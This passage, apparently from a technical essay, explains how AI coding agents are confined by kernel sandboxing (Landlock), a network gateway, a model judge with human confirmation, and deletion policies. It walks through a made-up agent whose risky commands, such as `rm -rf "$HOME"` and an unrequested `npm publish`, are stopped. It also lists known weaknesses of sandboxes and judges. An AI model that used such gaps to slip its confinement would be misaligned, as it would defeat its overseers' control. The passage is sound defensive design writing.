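A fixed rule is therefore better wherever someone can state the limit precisely. Anthropic has partly done this with categories of action that the judge should never approve, even if the user asks, such as sending secrets outside. However, a model still has to recognise that an action falls into one of these categories.

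### Confining the command

Confinement limits what an undecided command can do. The oldest form, file permissions, provides little protection if the agent uses the developer's account. A container gives a group of processes its own view of the files and the network. A system-call filter blocks whole kinds of request, such as mounting a disk. Linux's standard filter, seccomp, can't check the file names in a request, so it can't confine deletions to `build`.

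Landlock, a security feature of the Linux kernel, can restrict access by folder. *Landlock* (Salaün, 2026) explains that a process can apply it to itself without administrator rights. The process lists the kinds of access to deny by default, such as writing and deleting, and adds exceptions for particular folders. It then applies the rules and starts the command. Every process the command starts inherits the rules, and none can remove them. The same limits apply to `npm test`, the test program it starts and a script written a second earlier, without anyone having to predict what they do.

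These rules have limits of their own:

- Network rules refer to ports, which are numbered channels, and not to servers. A rule that allows port 443, the usual port for encrypted web traffic, allows it for every website. Restricting the agent to one server requires something else, such as a proxy.
- Permission for a folder covers everything inside it. A later exception can't exclude one secret file, so the secret should be kept elsewhere.
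- Older kernels support fewer restrictions. Salaün recommends that programs apply the ones available, which means the same policy can be weaker on an older machine. The first two versions, for example, can't stop a program from emptying a file.

Confinement is also hard to build correctly. *Traps and Pitfalls* (Garfinkel, 2003) describes lessons from Janus, a sandbox that paused sensitive system calls while a separate program decided whether to allow them.

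Janus sometimes duplicated the kernel's work incorrectly. It kept its own record of each network connection's type, but its programmers had overlooked a system call that could make the record out of date. The mistake remained for several years, although other people had read the code. The solution was to get the type from the kernel each time.

Programs can also affect files indirectly. A program that isn't allowed to open files can still create one by crashing, if the system saves a copy of its memory. Another process may read or change a file on the program's behalf.

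Files can change between the decision and the call, as in the example of the link called `latest`. Garfinkel tried to solve this with three successive rules that forbade some uses of links, but each rule missed some cases.

Even a correct refusal can cause trouble. Some programs start with administrator rights and then give them up. If a sandbox refuses the call that gives them up, and the program doesn't check for failure, it keeps running with full administrator rights. On the Solaris operating system, a refused call looked like a temporary interruption, so some programs kept retrying and hung.

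Garfinkel suggested moving more of these decisions into the kernel, using a framework for security modules that was then about to become part of Linux. Landlock, one such module, doesn't need a separate copy of the kernel's records, and the kernel checks access as part of the operation itself. Whoever writes the policy still has to consider which other processes the agent can reach.

Confinement also can't stop bad actions that its rules allow. For example, an agent that is allowed to upload files to a server can upload the wrong one.

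### Six commands in one project

This example uses a made-up coding agent that works on an online shop in `/work/shop`. The agent installs packages from a registry (a server that stores shared code) and needs one secret, the registry's access token. The developer's home folder is `/home/ana`.

The harness runs a few familiar read-only commands immediately. For the rest, it creates a copy-on-write layer over the project and then confines the command with Landlock, which permits changes only in the project and a temporary folder. It must create the layer first because a process under Landlock's file rules can't mount anything. The rules must also name the combined folder that the command will use, since Landlock treats it as separate from the layers beneath it.

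A container blocks all network traffic except through a gateway. The gateway allows downloads from the registry and adds the real token, since the agent has only a placeholder. The gateway holds uploads while a model judge compares them with the user's request, and a person must confirm any that the judge doesn't reject. When a command ends, a policy accepts its changes only if every deletion is in `build` or `node_modules`, the folder for installed packages.

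| Command | Situation | Layer that handles it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| `git status` | harmless | rule for familiar commands | runs immediately |
| `npm install date-fns` | harmless | gateway | downloads the package with the real token |
| `env` | prints all settings during debugging | placeholder for the secret | the real token doesn't appear |
| `rm -rf "$HOME"` | the agent thinks `HOME` is a temporary folder | Landlock | the kernel refuses, and the home folder survives |
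| `rm -r src` | the agent meant `build` | policy on the trial run | the harness discards the deletion |
| `npm publish` | the user asked only for release notes | model judge, then a person | the upload waits for a decision |

Landlock would allow `rm -r src`, because the source code is inside the project. The policy on deletions would allow `npm publish`, because publishing deletes nothing. Only uploads need the judge and the person, because the decision depends on the user's intention and other people may download the uploaded files before anyone can withdraw them.

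Every layer would still accept some mistakes, such as an edit that put the wrong minimum age in a sign-up form. A faulty package could also get through, because its installation scripts run within the agent's limits, but the package then becomes part of the shop and may later run on the company's servers, where none of these limits apply.
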